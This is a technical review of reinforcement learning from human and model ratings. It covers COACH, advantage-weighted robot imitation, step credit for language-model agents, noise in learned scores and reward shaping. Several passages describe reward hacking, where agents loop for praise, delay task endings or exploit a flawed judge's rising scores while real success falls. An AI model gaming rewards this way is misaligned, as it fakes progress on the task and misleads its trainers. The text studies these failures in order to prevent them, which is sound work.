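People do not always rate actions by their advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses how COACH behaves when the ratings are one-step rewards, advantages, or labels (1 for the right action and 0 for any other).

COACH's update contains no discount factor, so with one-step rewards as ratings it behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 now, or 4 now and another 10 one step later. The second option is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH prefers the second option even in a task where γ is 0.5.

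Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. It clears the trace at the start of each episode and does not let it fade during the episode. The total number attached to an action is then the discounted sum of its own rating and all later ones:

- If ratings are rewards, this sum is the return, so E-COACH is an ordinary policy-gradient method.
- If ratings are advantages, the later ones average out at zero under the agent's own policy, leaving the action's own advantage plus some noise.
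- If ratings are labels, an agent collects the most by choosing the right action at every step.

Convergence here means reaching a point where the gradient is zero, such as a local optimum, which need not be the best policy. The proof for labels adds them up over an endless task, so it does not cover a task that ends at its goal, where an agent could collect more labels by delaying the end, as Knox and Stone's agents did with praise. Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH only with programmed ratings in a grid world, where it did well with all three kinds. In their abstract, they list advantages among the ratings that can mislead the original COACH, but in their analysis they conclude that COACH should converge with advantages.

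### A model in place of the person

COACH stops learning when the trainer stops rating. With a rating model, the updates can continue:

θ ← θ + α Ĥ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

On average, this update raises the predicted rating of the agent's next action, ignoring later steps. If Ĥ stays fixed, the robot at the junction eventually goes ahead every time, even if the predicted rating for going ahead is only slightly higher than for the other actions. The rule doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

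If the ratings estimate advantages, a model fitted to them goes out of date as the agent improves. If they estimate action values, the program can avoid this by computing a new advantage from the current policy, Ĥ(s, a) − Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) Ĥ(s, a′).

### Copying good actions more than bad ones

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour by imitating it selectively. Its target is the exponentially weighted policy from the KL derivation, with the advantage as the score:

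π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/T)

The reference policy is whatever produced the recordings, and the temperature T is the inverse of the weight β. To approach this target, the program adjusts the policy to maximise

Σ exp(A(s, a)/T) log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all recorded states and actions. Without the exponential, this is plain imitation, often called behaviour cloning. The recordings already contain each action about as often as the reference policy takes it, so multiplying each example by its exponential weight produces the target's proportions.

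Suppose the recordings contain 200 visits to the junction. The average predicted rating is 0.025, which gives the advantages below:

| | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded choices | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Predicted rating Ĥ | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Advantage | −0.525 | 0.975 | −0.025 |
| Weight of each example at T = 1 | 0.59 | 2.65 | 0.98 |
| Choices × weight | 59 | 146 | 44 |
| New policy at T = 1 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
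| New policy at T = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

At T = 1, these are the same probabilities that exponential weighting gave at the moment of choice. A robot that applies the score when it chooses has to run the rating model at every step, and without that model its probabilities return to 0.50, 0.275 and 0.225. AWR instead stores the new probabilities in the policy's parameters, so the rating model can be deleted afterward. The effects of any errors in the scores are stored there too, and removing them requires retraining.

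AWR's weights are always positive, so it copies bad actions less but never directly lowers their probability, whereas a policy gradient does so after a negative rating. AWR also cannot teach an action missing from the recordings, however highly the reward model would score it.

### Weighted imitation on robots

Selective imitation is attractive because robot recordings vary in quality and good ones are expensive. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied it to 200 hours of recordings of people folding T-shirts with a pair of remote-controlled robot arms.

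For part of the data, annotators marked where each stage of the task, such as flattening the shirt, began and ended. The researchers turned these marks into progress labels from 0 to 1, using each stage's average share of the total time. If the stages before flattening take 10% of the time on average and flattening takes 40%, a shirt halfway through flattening has a progress label of 0.3, however long the person took. Labels based only on elapsed time had given shirts in the same flattened state values between 0.2 and 0.8.

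They fitted a model to predict progress from video, then weighted each piece of a recording by how much the predicted progress rose over it. The weight increases in a straight line from 0 to 1 instead of exponentially, and movements that lose progress get a weight of 0. The policies started from the same pretrained robot model, and the table shows successes in 12 attempts:

| Training data and weights | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
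|---|---|---|
| All recordings, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Recordings under two minutes, equal weights | 7 | 0 |
| All recordings, weights from an earlier progress model | 6 | 3 |
| All recordings, weights from SARM | 10 | 8 |

When the shirt was already flat, discarding slow recordings did nearly as well as weighting, and the difference between 7 and 10 successes in 12 attempts could be chance. The results on the crumpled shirt are better evidence for weighting. The quality of the progress model also mattered, since weighting with the earlier model produced a much smaller gain with the same policy and data.

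*ARM* (2026) simplifies the labelling. People only say whether a robot made progress, made no progress or lost progress between two moments. A model fitted to these answers then labels the remaining recordings.

*ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from human corrections instead. An operator watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail. The frames just before the takeover show a failure and those after it show a recovery, so nobody has to label them separately.

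Their model compares two frames and predicts how far the task advanced between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. For demonstrations and recoveries, the training target is the actual time between the frames. For failures, the researchers require only that the score be below a small negative number, because a robot that is stuck and a robot that knocks something over lose different amounts of progress. They also end each comparison at the moment of takeover. Without this limit, the average score just before takeovers on one task was +0.15 instead of −0.16, because the robot got credit for the operator's rescue.

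The weight of each frame in imitation has two factors:

weight = (1 + stage difficulty / average difficulty) × exp(progress score / T)

The exponential term comes from AWR. A stage's difficulty is the share of attempts reaching it in which the operator had to step in, with a small correction for stages the robot rarely reached. Ordinary imitation weights each stage by its length, so a brief but difficult grasp has little influence. The difficulty factor doubles the usual weight of a stage of average difficulty and triples that of a stage twice as difficult.

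Gu and colleagues tested the method on mixing a whiskey sour, which has 17 stages, and clearing a table, which has 21. They ran 30 trials per task. The last three methods in the table use the same progress scores:

| Method | Whiskey sour | Clearing a table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations only | 0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Also imitating corrections, without progress scores | 30.0% | 46.7% | 38.3% |
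| AWR | 26.7% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' straight-line weights | 46.7% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Progress and stage difficulty | 76.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |

The fair baseline is 38.3%, because the policy in the first row never saw the corrections. Over that baseline, AWR gained only 5 points, or three more successes in 60 trials, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came with the difficulty factor, which also comes from human takeovers but measures where the robot fails rather than how good an action is.

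The choice of progress model also affected success rates. With the same weighting formula, Gu and colleagues' model led to an average success rate of 70.8% over these two tasks and four simulated ones, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier progress model. There was no gain on a simulated pouring task. Spilled liquid cannot be put back, so operators took over before anything went wrong, and the recordings contained few clear failures.

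### Telling the policy which actions were good

AWR makes little use of bad recordings, although they also contain information. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) raises this objection and instead uses advantage conditioning. The policy learns from every recorded action, with an extra input that indicates whether the action's advantage was high or low. When the policy controls the robot, the program sets this input to "high".

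The policy then imitates good actions, having also learned from bad ones what to avoid. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a "high" label, divided by its ordinary probability, is proportional to the chance that the action deserves the label. Setting the input to "high" therefore multiplies the ordinary policy by that chance, much as Advise multiplies it by the probability that an action is right. Raising the ratio to a power β strengthens the effect.

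The advantages in this system come from a value model rather than from people's ratings. The model learns from the outcomes of past attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. People mark whether an attempt succeeded and correct the robot, and the corrections become extra training examples. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains also reflect more practice and new corrections, so they do not measure the effect of the conditioning alone.

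*UR-VC* (2026) isolates the effect of conditioning better because both policies used the same recordings and training schedule. The policy trained with labels folded garments successfully 142 times out of 180, compared with 131 for the policy without them, a difference that could be chance. The labels came from elapsed time, corrected by an algorithm, rather than from human judgements of progress.

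Human corrections can also limit a reinforcement learning policy. *BEE* (2026) fits a model that predicts how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent such corrections are in each direction. The policy must stay close to the predicted correction in directions where people are consistent and has more freedom elsewhere, so the learned model sets a separate weight for each part of an action.

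### Step credit for language-model agents

A language model that shops online or plays a text game may take fifty steps before it learns whether it succeeded. A common training method, GRPO, has the model try the same task several times and gives each attempt the advantage

A_attempt = (outcome − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every step in an attempt gets this number. With outcomes of 1 for success and 0 for failure, one success in four attempts gives each step of the successful attempt 1.73 and each step of the other three −0.58. If all four fail, every step gets zero, and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

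The remedy is to calculate a second advantage from scores for single steps and add it with a weight:

A_step total = A_attempt + β A_step

With β = 1, a useless step with a step advantage of −1 in the successful attempt now gets 0.73 instead of 1.73. A useful step with a step advantage of +1 in a failed attempt gets 0.42 instead of −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it. In the two systems below, the step scores come from outcomes or from another model, not from people.

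Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, call their method iStar. It trains a second language model, π_r, on pairs of attempts in which one had a better outcome. The score of a step is

Ĥ(s, a) = (1/β′) log(π_r(a | s) / π_old(a | s))

where π_old is the agent's policy before the latest update and β′ is a constant. This is the exponential weighting formula solved for the score, leaving out a term that is the same for every action. Training raises the total score of the better attempt above that of the worse one. A step gets a high score if the second model finds it more probable than the agent did. Both models keep learning during training, so the scorer continues to see the agent's current behaviour.

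On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with iStar had a success rate of 86.5%, compared with 77.4% when the same reinforcement learning method used outcomes alone. On a box-pushing puzzle, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. Both results are averages of three runs. In a single-run comparison on WebShop, adding the step scores to the outcome reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3%, while calculating separate advantages for the step scores and the outcome reward gave 89.1%.

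Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on social conversations, where GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal. They report improvements of 14% and 48% on the hard conversations, but the scores rose only from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 2% and 7%.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that outputs a probability for a yes-or-no question, instead of training a scorer. For each step, the question is whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The model's input includes the log of the attempt and whether the attempt succeeded. The step advantage is the step's probability minus the average probability for the same task, divided by the standard deviation.

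They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed for 9 of the 16 tasks in ALFWorld and 14 of the 16 in WebShop, so for most tasks the outcomes could not show which steps were better. The final success rates were:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with step credit |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
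| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

Fan and colleagues compared each WebShop step only with steps of the same kind, because comparing it with all steps can teach the agent to browse without buying, although it can succeed only by buying something. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases get low scores and its searches get high ones. Suppose purchases average 0.2, searches 0.8 and all steps 0.6. A fairly good purchase that scores 0.4 is below the overall average, so the update makes it less likely. When it is compared only with other purchases, it is above their average of 0.2 and has a positive advantage.

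The added term is a policy gradient that uses the step scores as immediate rewards. This is COACH's rule with scores from a model instead of feedback from a person. Fan and colleagues note that the term can change which policy the agent finally learns. They also don't know what data Jev was trained on, so that data may have included these two public tests. As a check, they replaced Jev's answers with a simple rule that credited any valid, non-repeated step that had an effect. With this rule, the agent learned to keep looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11% of seen rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO alone and 72% with Jev's scores.

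## What random error in the scores does to a policy

Every method so far relies on scores that are partly wrong, because people make mistakes and a rating model learns from a limited number of ratings. The harm depends on whether the error changes between visits, how the policy uses the score, and how large the weight β is.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Suppose going ahead at the junction is right, and the trainer rates it +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise, with each rating independent of the others. The long-run average rating is 0.6, and the average of n ratings typically differs from it by 0.8/√n, which is 0.4 after four ratings and 0.04 after 400. It takes about 7 ratings for the long-run average to be twice the typical error if the trainer is right 80% of the time, but 96 if the trainer is right 60% of the time.

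Now suppose that a model learns from the first four ratings of each action and the trainer then leaves. For about 27 of every 1,000 good actions, at least three of the four ratings will be wrong, and the model will predict a negative rating on every later visit. A neural network can also spread such an error to similar states.

New ratings would average out random error, but not the consistent errors of a misspecified score. Once Ĥ replaces the person, no new ratings arrive, so the random error becomes permanent. Training the model for too long makes the error worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites evidence that deep networks first learn general patterns and later fit the individual mistakes in their data. Theoretical guarantees for fitting methods offer little protection because they often assume perfect ratings. For example, Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rater's true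 reward function is among the solutions to their ranking loss only if the ratings contain no noise.

### Choosing the highest score

Even if a model's errors average to zero across all actions, its error for the action it ranks highest tends to be positive, because a positive error makes an action more likely to rank highest. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this result, which comes from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler.

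Suppose several actions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the highest score is too high by 0.85σ with three actions, 1.54σ with ten, and about 2.2σ with forty, as when a program compares forty candidate tokens.

The proof that the average cannot be negative is short. Let c be the chosen action, b the one that is truly best, and H the true score. Then

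Ĥ(c) − H(c) ≥ Ĥ(b) − H(b)

because c has at least as high an estimate as b and no higher a true score. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

Overrating an action does no harm by itself if the actions are equally good, but it causes problems when they differ or when the agent weighs the score against something else. With action biasing on the mountain car task at a weight of 100, errors with a spread of only 0.1 give the highest-scoring of three equally good actions a false advantage worth 8.5 steps of task reward.

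Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated what happens when three actions have evenly spaced true scores:

| Gap between neighbouring true scores | Chance of choosing the best action | Average overrating of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85σ |
| 1σ | 73% | 0.54σ |
| 2σ | 92% | 0.21σ |
| 3σ | 98% | 0.07σ |

The original paper's estimate of the overrating at a gap of 1σ was too low, at 0.22σ, so the problem fades more slowly than the paper suggested.

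In the 1σ row, the overall success rate starts at 73% whether the error is redrawn on each visit or fixed in a fitted model. An agent whose error is redrawn picks the best action on 73% of its visits to any junction, and it can do better by averaging the scores over many visits. An agent using a fitted model picks the best action every time at 73% of junctions and never at the other 27%, so more visits don't improve its success rate.

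Errors that all actions share do less damage. If the model scores every action in a state 0.5 too high, the actions stay in the same order. Ben-Haim's notes include an example with two equal options whose estimates are each one unit too high or too low. On average, the chosen option is overrated by half a unit if the errors are independent and by zero if they are identical.

### Exponential weights magnify the largest errors

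In exponential weighting, a score that equals the true score plus a normal error ε gives the correct weight multiplied by exp(βε). Positive errors raise this factor more than equal negative errors lower it, so its average is above 1:

E[exp(βε)] = exp(β²σ²/2)

This inflation cancels out if every action's score is equally uncertain, because the probabilities must add up to one. If some scores are more uncertain than others, it favours the actions with the most uncertain scores. Suppose a robot learns by advantage-weighted regression from 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar actions of equal quality. If the model scores the familiar actions exactly and the unfamiliar ones with an error of σ = 1, then at β = 1 the unfamiliar actions get about 62% of the total weight.

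A few large errors can also dominate the rest. The standard measure of this is the effective share of samples, which is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. For normal errors and otherwise equal scores, it works out as

exp(β²σ²)/exp(2β²σ²) = exp(−β²σ²)

| β × σ | Average inflation of a weight | Effective share | 1,000 examples are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
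| 0.5 | 1.13 | 78% | 779 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 37% | 368 |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 11% | 105 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 1.8% | 18 |

At βσ = 2, a robot with 1,000 recorded actions of equal quality learns mostly from the few dozen that the reward model happened to overrate most. More recordings reduce the variance, but the reward model still overrates the same kinds of action.

### Noise in the learning update

If g, the number that a policy gradient attaches to each action, contains fresh noise that averages zero whatever the action, the noise also averages zero in the update:

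E[(g + ε) ∇ log π(a | s)] = E[g ∇ log π(a | s)]

If the error is redrawn each time an action is scored and averages zero, the policy's updates become more erratic but still point in the right direction on average. The agent then needs more experience or a smaller learning rate. A fixed error ε(s, a) does not cancel, because it depends on the action, and it adds a second policy gradient that makes overrated actions more probable. If the reward model is frozen and there is no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, even a tiny fixed error can eventually determine which of several equally good actions the policy favors.

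Reversed ratings are a special case because the noise depends on the true answer. If a checker reverses each right-or-wrong rating with probability p, a response with a true reward of r receives p + (1 − 2p)r on average. This multiplies all differences between responses' average rewards by 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 at p = 0.2 and 0.2 at p = 0.4. Learning slows but keeps its direction as long as p is below 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a checker by its distance from random guessing, which in this case is 1 − 2p.

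Normalisation can undo this result, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can turn tiny random differences into a full-sized update. Suppose a noisy model scores four equally good responses 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the scores had been 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage. When they trained image generators with learned scores, the scores kept rising while the pictures became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, depending on the reward model. They instead used a different kind of model to compare the images in pairs, and rewarded each image by its share of wins. This raised the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84%.

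However, the argument for win rates is weaker than the result. If the comparison model ranked the four nearly tied images in the same order, their win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates therefore help only if comparisons order similar images correctly more often than scores do.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives extra weight to tasks on which almost every attempt succeeds or fails. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, while a correct attempt in a group that is half right gets 1.

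Dividing by the standard deviation can make fresh noise push the policy consistently in the wrong direction. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome.

Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's predictions cluster around that value. Raising the prediction slightly gains 1/0.8 = 1.25 units of reward per unit of change if the outcome is yes, and loses 1/0.2 = 5 if it is no. The average change in reward is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so the prediction should stay where it is. But rewards within a group are about four times as spread out when the outcome is no. Dividing the rewards by their spread makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the average becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which pushes the prediction towards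 certainty.

This happened in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments on artificial data, where GRPO's predictions went to the most extreme values available. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without the division. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the gaps were 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of outcomes on the predicted side of 50% hardly changed, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

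### Tests with fresh noise

In an early test, Arakawa and colleagues trained DQN-TAMER with simulated trainers that often gave no rating and gave some ratings up to two steps late. Rarer ratings slowed every method but hurt Deep TAMER most because it had no task reward to learn from. DQN-TAMER still learned even though it assumed the wrong distribution of delays.

They also built a toy car that learned its way through a real maze from a person's facial expressions. The program counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car still learned, which is plausible because, by the formula for reversed ratings, such errors leave 70% of the signal if they are independent. But the researchers present the car only as a demonstration, and a program that always misread one person's smile would make fixed errors rather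 than independent ones.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured the effect of fresh noise on language models more carefully. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, each with three tests, and reversed test results at random, drawing new errors whenever a problem came up again. When they reversed all the results for a group of attempts together, performance late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of noise-free training at error rates up to 20%. It was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40% and above. Because they used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

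The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. The table shows final scores, roughly the share of tests passed, with an error rate of 10% in the middle four rows:

| Source of the training reward | Final score |
|---|---|
| Correct test results | 0.884 |
| All results for a group sometimes reversed | 0.883 |
| One test sometimes reversed for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All results for one attempt sometimes reversed | 0.863 |
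| Single results sometimes reversed | 0.852 |
| A 30-billion-parameter model predicts the results | 0.869 |
| A 4-billion-parameter model predicts the results | 0.652 |

Reversing every result in a group reverses its advantages. If this happens to each group with probability p, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size. Reversing individual results changes how the attempts rank within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies some of these changes. This explanation fits the results, although most noise settings had only two runs.

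The last two rows are closer to the case of an agent with a rating model, because the judges' errors depend on the program being scored. The smaller judge's scores rose during training while the share of tests passed fell. Each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in accuracy as well as in the pattern of their errors, so the experiment shows that a poor judge can undo learning but not how much of the damage came from repeated errors. Plesner and colleagues say that their random noise does not model a checker's permanent blind spots.

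### Tests with fixed errors

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on problems with wrong answer keys, so the same wrong answer earned a reward every time a problem came up. With every key wrong, accuracy was 8.5–10% lower than with correct keys. Even with only 10% of the keys wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

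Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses from the same set of wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those "wrong" answers were right, and removed them. They also tested real human errors, which they found in 372 of 600 exercises that ask a model to write a database query. Correcting these errors raised the trained models' accuracy by 5.7–12.1%.

Zhu and Kang found that five improved training algorithms did no better than GRPO when half of the mathematics answer keys were wrong. One was designed for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rates. An error rate describes how often a checker is wrong but not which answers it gets wrong, so it is of limited use against errors tied to particular questions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) has the same limitation because it also relies on error rates, which it estimates from held-out data when the scores come from a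 reward model.

The percentages in these two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, partly because the tasks and models differed. Reversing half of all results at random also leaves no information about which program is better, whereas a data set with half of its answer keys wrong still has the other half right. Even a wrong key rejects most wrong answers, as a correct key would. The contrast supports distinguishing fresh errors from fixed ones, but no experiment here compares them at the same rate on the same task.

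### When the policy shapes its own reward

Zhu and Kang took the wrong answers in their answer keys from the model they were training, which already tended to give them. As a result, the model collected 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, and its answers became less varied. A self-rewarding system creates the same feedback loop by design, because the model scores its own answers.

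*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a model answers a question several times and agreement among its answers serves as the reward. A hard reward gives 1 to the most common answer and 0 to the others. A soft reward gives each answer a score equal to the share of attempts that agree with it.

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give one answer and 4 give another, and one of the two is right. The average error in the reward is then:

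| | Majority is right | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reward | 0 | 1 |
| Soft reward | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When the model is confident, the errors are small if it is right and large if it is wrong. More attempts don't help, because they only make it more certain which answer is the most common. Each update then makes that answer more common, so the noise depends on the policy and changes over time.

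Tan and colleagues separated the effects of different reward errors by adding them artificially to the rewards of a small model learning arithmetic. As the noise increased, learning slowed and then collapsed. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the errors to the model's own predictions helped when its majority answer was right and hurt when that answer was wrong.

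Their remedy trains two models on different questions and takes the reward from their combined answers. It also leans more on the majority answer when the two models together are confident in it, and selects which attempts to learn from. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Training | One attempt | At least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Hard reward from one model | 33.0% | 47.1% |
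| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The reported 6.2% improvement over the best earlier method is relative, and amounts to 2.2 points. In the last column, every self-rewarding method, including the new one, left the model able to solve fewer problems in eight attempts than before training. Using two models weakens the self-rewarding loop but doesn't remove it, because both models can still agree on a wrong answer.

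### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to lower β. Halving it when βσ = 2 raises the effective share of samples from 1.8% to 37%, but also halves the influence of every correct score, so the scores help the agent less.

Bayesian statistics suggests how far to go. If true scores vary between actions with a spread of κ, and both scores and errors are normally distributed, the best estimate moves each score towards the average by keeping only a fraction of its distance from it:

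κ²/(κ² + σ²)

Random error can be corrected for by shrinking each score toward the mean. The corrected score keeps half its distance from the mean if the errors are as large as the true differences, and a fifth if they are twice as large. Smith and Winkler proved that choosing by these corrected scores removes the overrating of the chosen action, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the same approach. Ben-Haim objects that the correction requires knowing the distributions of both the true values and the errors. Rating some actions twice would show how noisy the trainer's ratings are, but not how wrong the model is in states that nobody rated.

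Annealing eventually removes the influence of correct scores as well as errors, so it cannot help where the learned score is the only goal. It also does not account for how reliable each score is. When Tan and colleagues replaced their confidence-based mixture of hard and soft rewards with one that depended only on time, the rewards became less accurate.

Averaging several models reduces errors that differ between them. With K models whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the spread of the average is

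σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging four models with independent errors halves the spread of the error, from σ to 0.5σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reduce it only to 0.79σ, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.71σ. Models that learn from the same ratings share the mistakes in those ratings, so using different trainers or different data helps more than adding copies. In Tan and colleagues' tests, performance fell sharply without the second model. This method requires training and running K models, though Tan and colleagues merged theirs into one at the end.

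Keeping only the judgements that people agree on can also remove noise before a model learns from it. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extracted 1.2 million yes-or-no judgements from written comments on language-model answers, then kept only the roughly 100,000 that matched a judgement from every other annotator. They accepted the loss because they had plenty of data, which someone with a few hundred ratings would not have.

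A cautious estimate averages the models' scores, then lowers the result where the models disagree. Suppose four models rate going ahead at 1.6, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, and turning right at 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. Going ahead has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.65. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 0.15 and 0.60, so the robot turns right. For exponential weighting with normal errors, subtracting βσ²/2 from each score exactly cancels the average inflation of the weights, but the few largest errors still dominate them. Cautious estimates also steer the agent away from unfamiliar actions that may be good, and they don't correct errors that all the models share.

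The program can also reduce or ignore the score where it seems unreliable. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each response in two ways, uses both assessments to estimate how reliable the score is, and shrinks the update for groups of responses with unreliable scores. In a medical reasoning test, this improved the answers according to an independent judge. The method requires a second assessment of every response, and if both assessments miss the same problem, they will agree and the score will look reliable. An agent that ignores the reward model in unfamiliar states also loses the model's guidance where its own value estimates are least developed.

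Two other methods keep individual rewards from driving the update directly. *VIMPO* (2026) first builds the rewards into a value estimate, then improves the policy from that estimate. With 25% of rewards reversed, it learned faster than GRPO over the first 200 training steps, but that is too few steps to show how well either method would eventually perform. *VRPO* (2025) gives the value model extra training to pick out the useful signal in noisy rewards, and raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 42.4%. A value model can smooth out errors that vary each time, but it will also learn a wrong score if that score is repeated every time.

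## Systematic error: repeated steps, exploited scores and training collapse

An agent can find a consistent error in a learned score and exploit it repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score goes up but the agent does no better at what the score was meant to measure. The damage depends partly on how the algorithm combines the scores from many steps. One kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged even if that reward is completely wrong, so it is a useful standard for judging other kinds.

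### Why some bonuses cancel

The theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 covers bonuses of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a state's potential. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. The same argument works from any later state. The best achievable values with and without the bonus are therefore related by

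Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In a task that never ends, the last term of the sum shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

When a trainer gave +1 for each step forward, the agent that stepped back and forth endlessly between two squares earned a total of 5.3 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the bonuses instead come from potentials of 0 and 1 on the two squares, the step forward earns 0.9 and the step back earns −1, which discounting reduces to −0.9, so the loop earns a total of zero. Bahrpeyma notes that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses even though the total cancels.

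A bad potential can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes potentials from a model that estimates from images how close the agent is to its goal. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora that explains why the best policy stays the same. For a Q-learning agent that keeps its values in a table, the bonuses have the same effect as adding Φ(s) to every starting value, much as Q augmentation adds βĤ.

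The proof has conditions that a learned potential can easily break. One is that the potential must be zero at every final state. Suppose an agent can leave a building by two exits, where the potential is 2 at the first and 0 at the second. Leaving by the first exit after T steps earns a bonus of 2γᵀ, which may outweigh a better task reward at the second. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero for a final state, so the program has to set the potential to zero there. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which states the theorem for agents whose potential depends on the whole history, adds that the bonus must use the same discount factor as the return.

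Researchers disagree about potentials that change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply to one that changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. Bahrpeyma reconciles the two by explaining that the bonuses cancel if each one uses the old state's potential when the agent left it and the new state's potential when the agent reached it. They do not cancel if the program stores old experience and later recalculates only one of the two terms. Devlin and Kudenko's proof also concerns only which policy is best, not whether a deep network will find it while its rewards keep changing.

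Group normalisation also weakens the guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, adds a bonus of this form but divides it by the spread within a group of attempts. The paper therefore presents the theorem as an argument for the bonus, not as a guarantee for the whole method.

### Why a score for an action does not cancel

If an algorithm adds a predicted rating at every step, the return grows by

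β[Ĥ(s₀, a₀) + γĤ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Ĥ(s₂, a₂) + …]

The terms in the sum don't cancel, so the total depends on the path the agent takes. An agent can raise the total by taking highly rated actions more often or by making the episode longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour delaying the end of a task. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate, but it can still make a worse path score higher than a better one.

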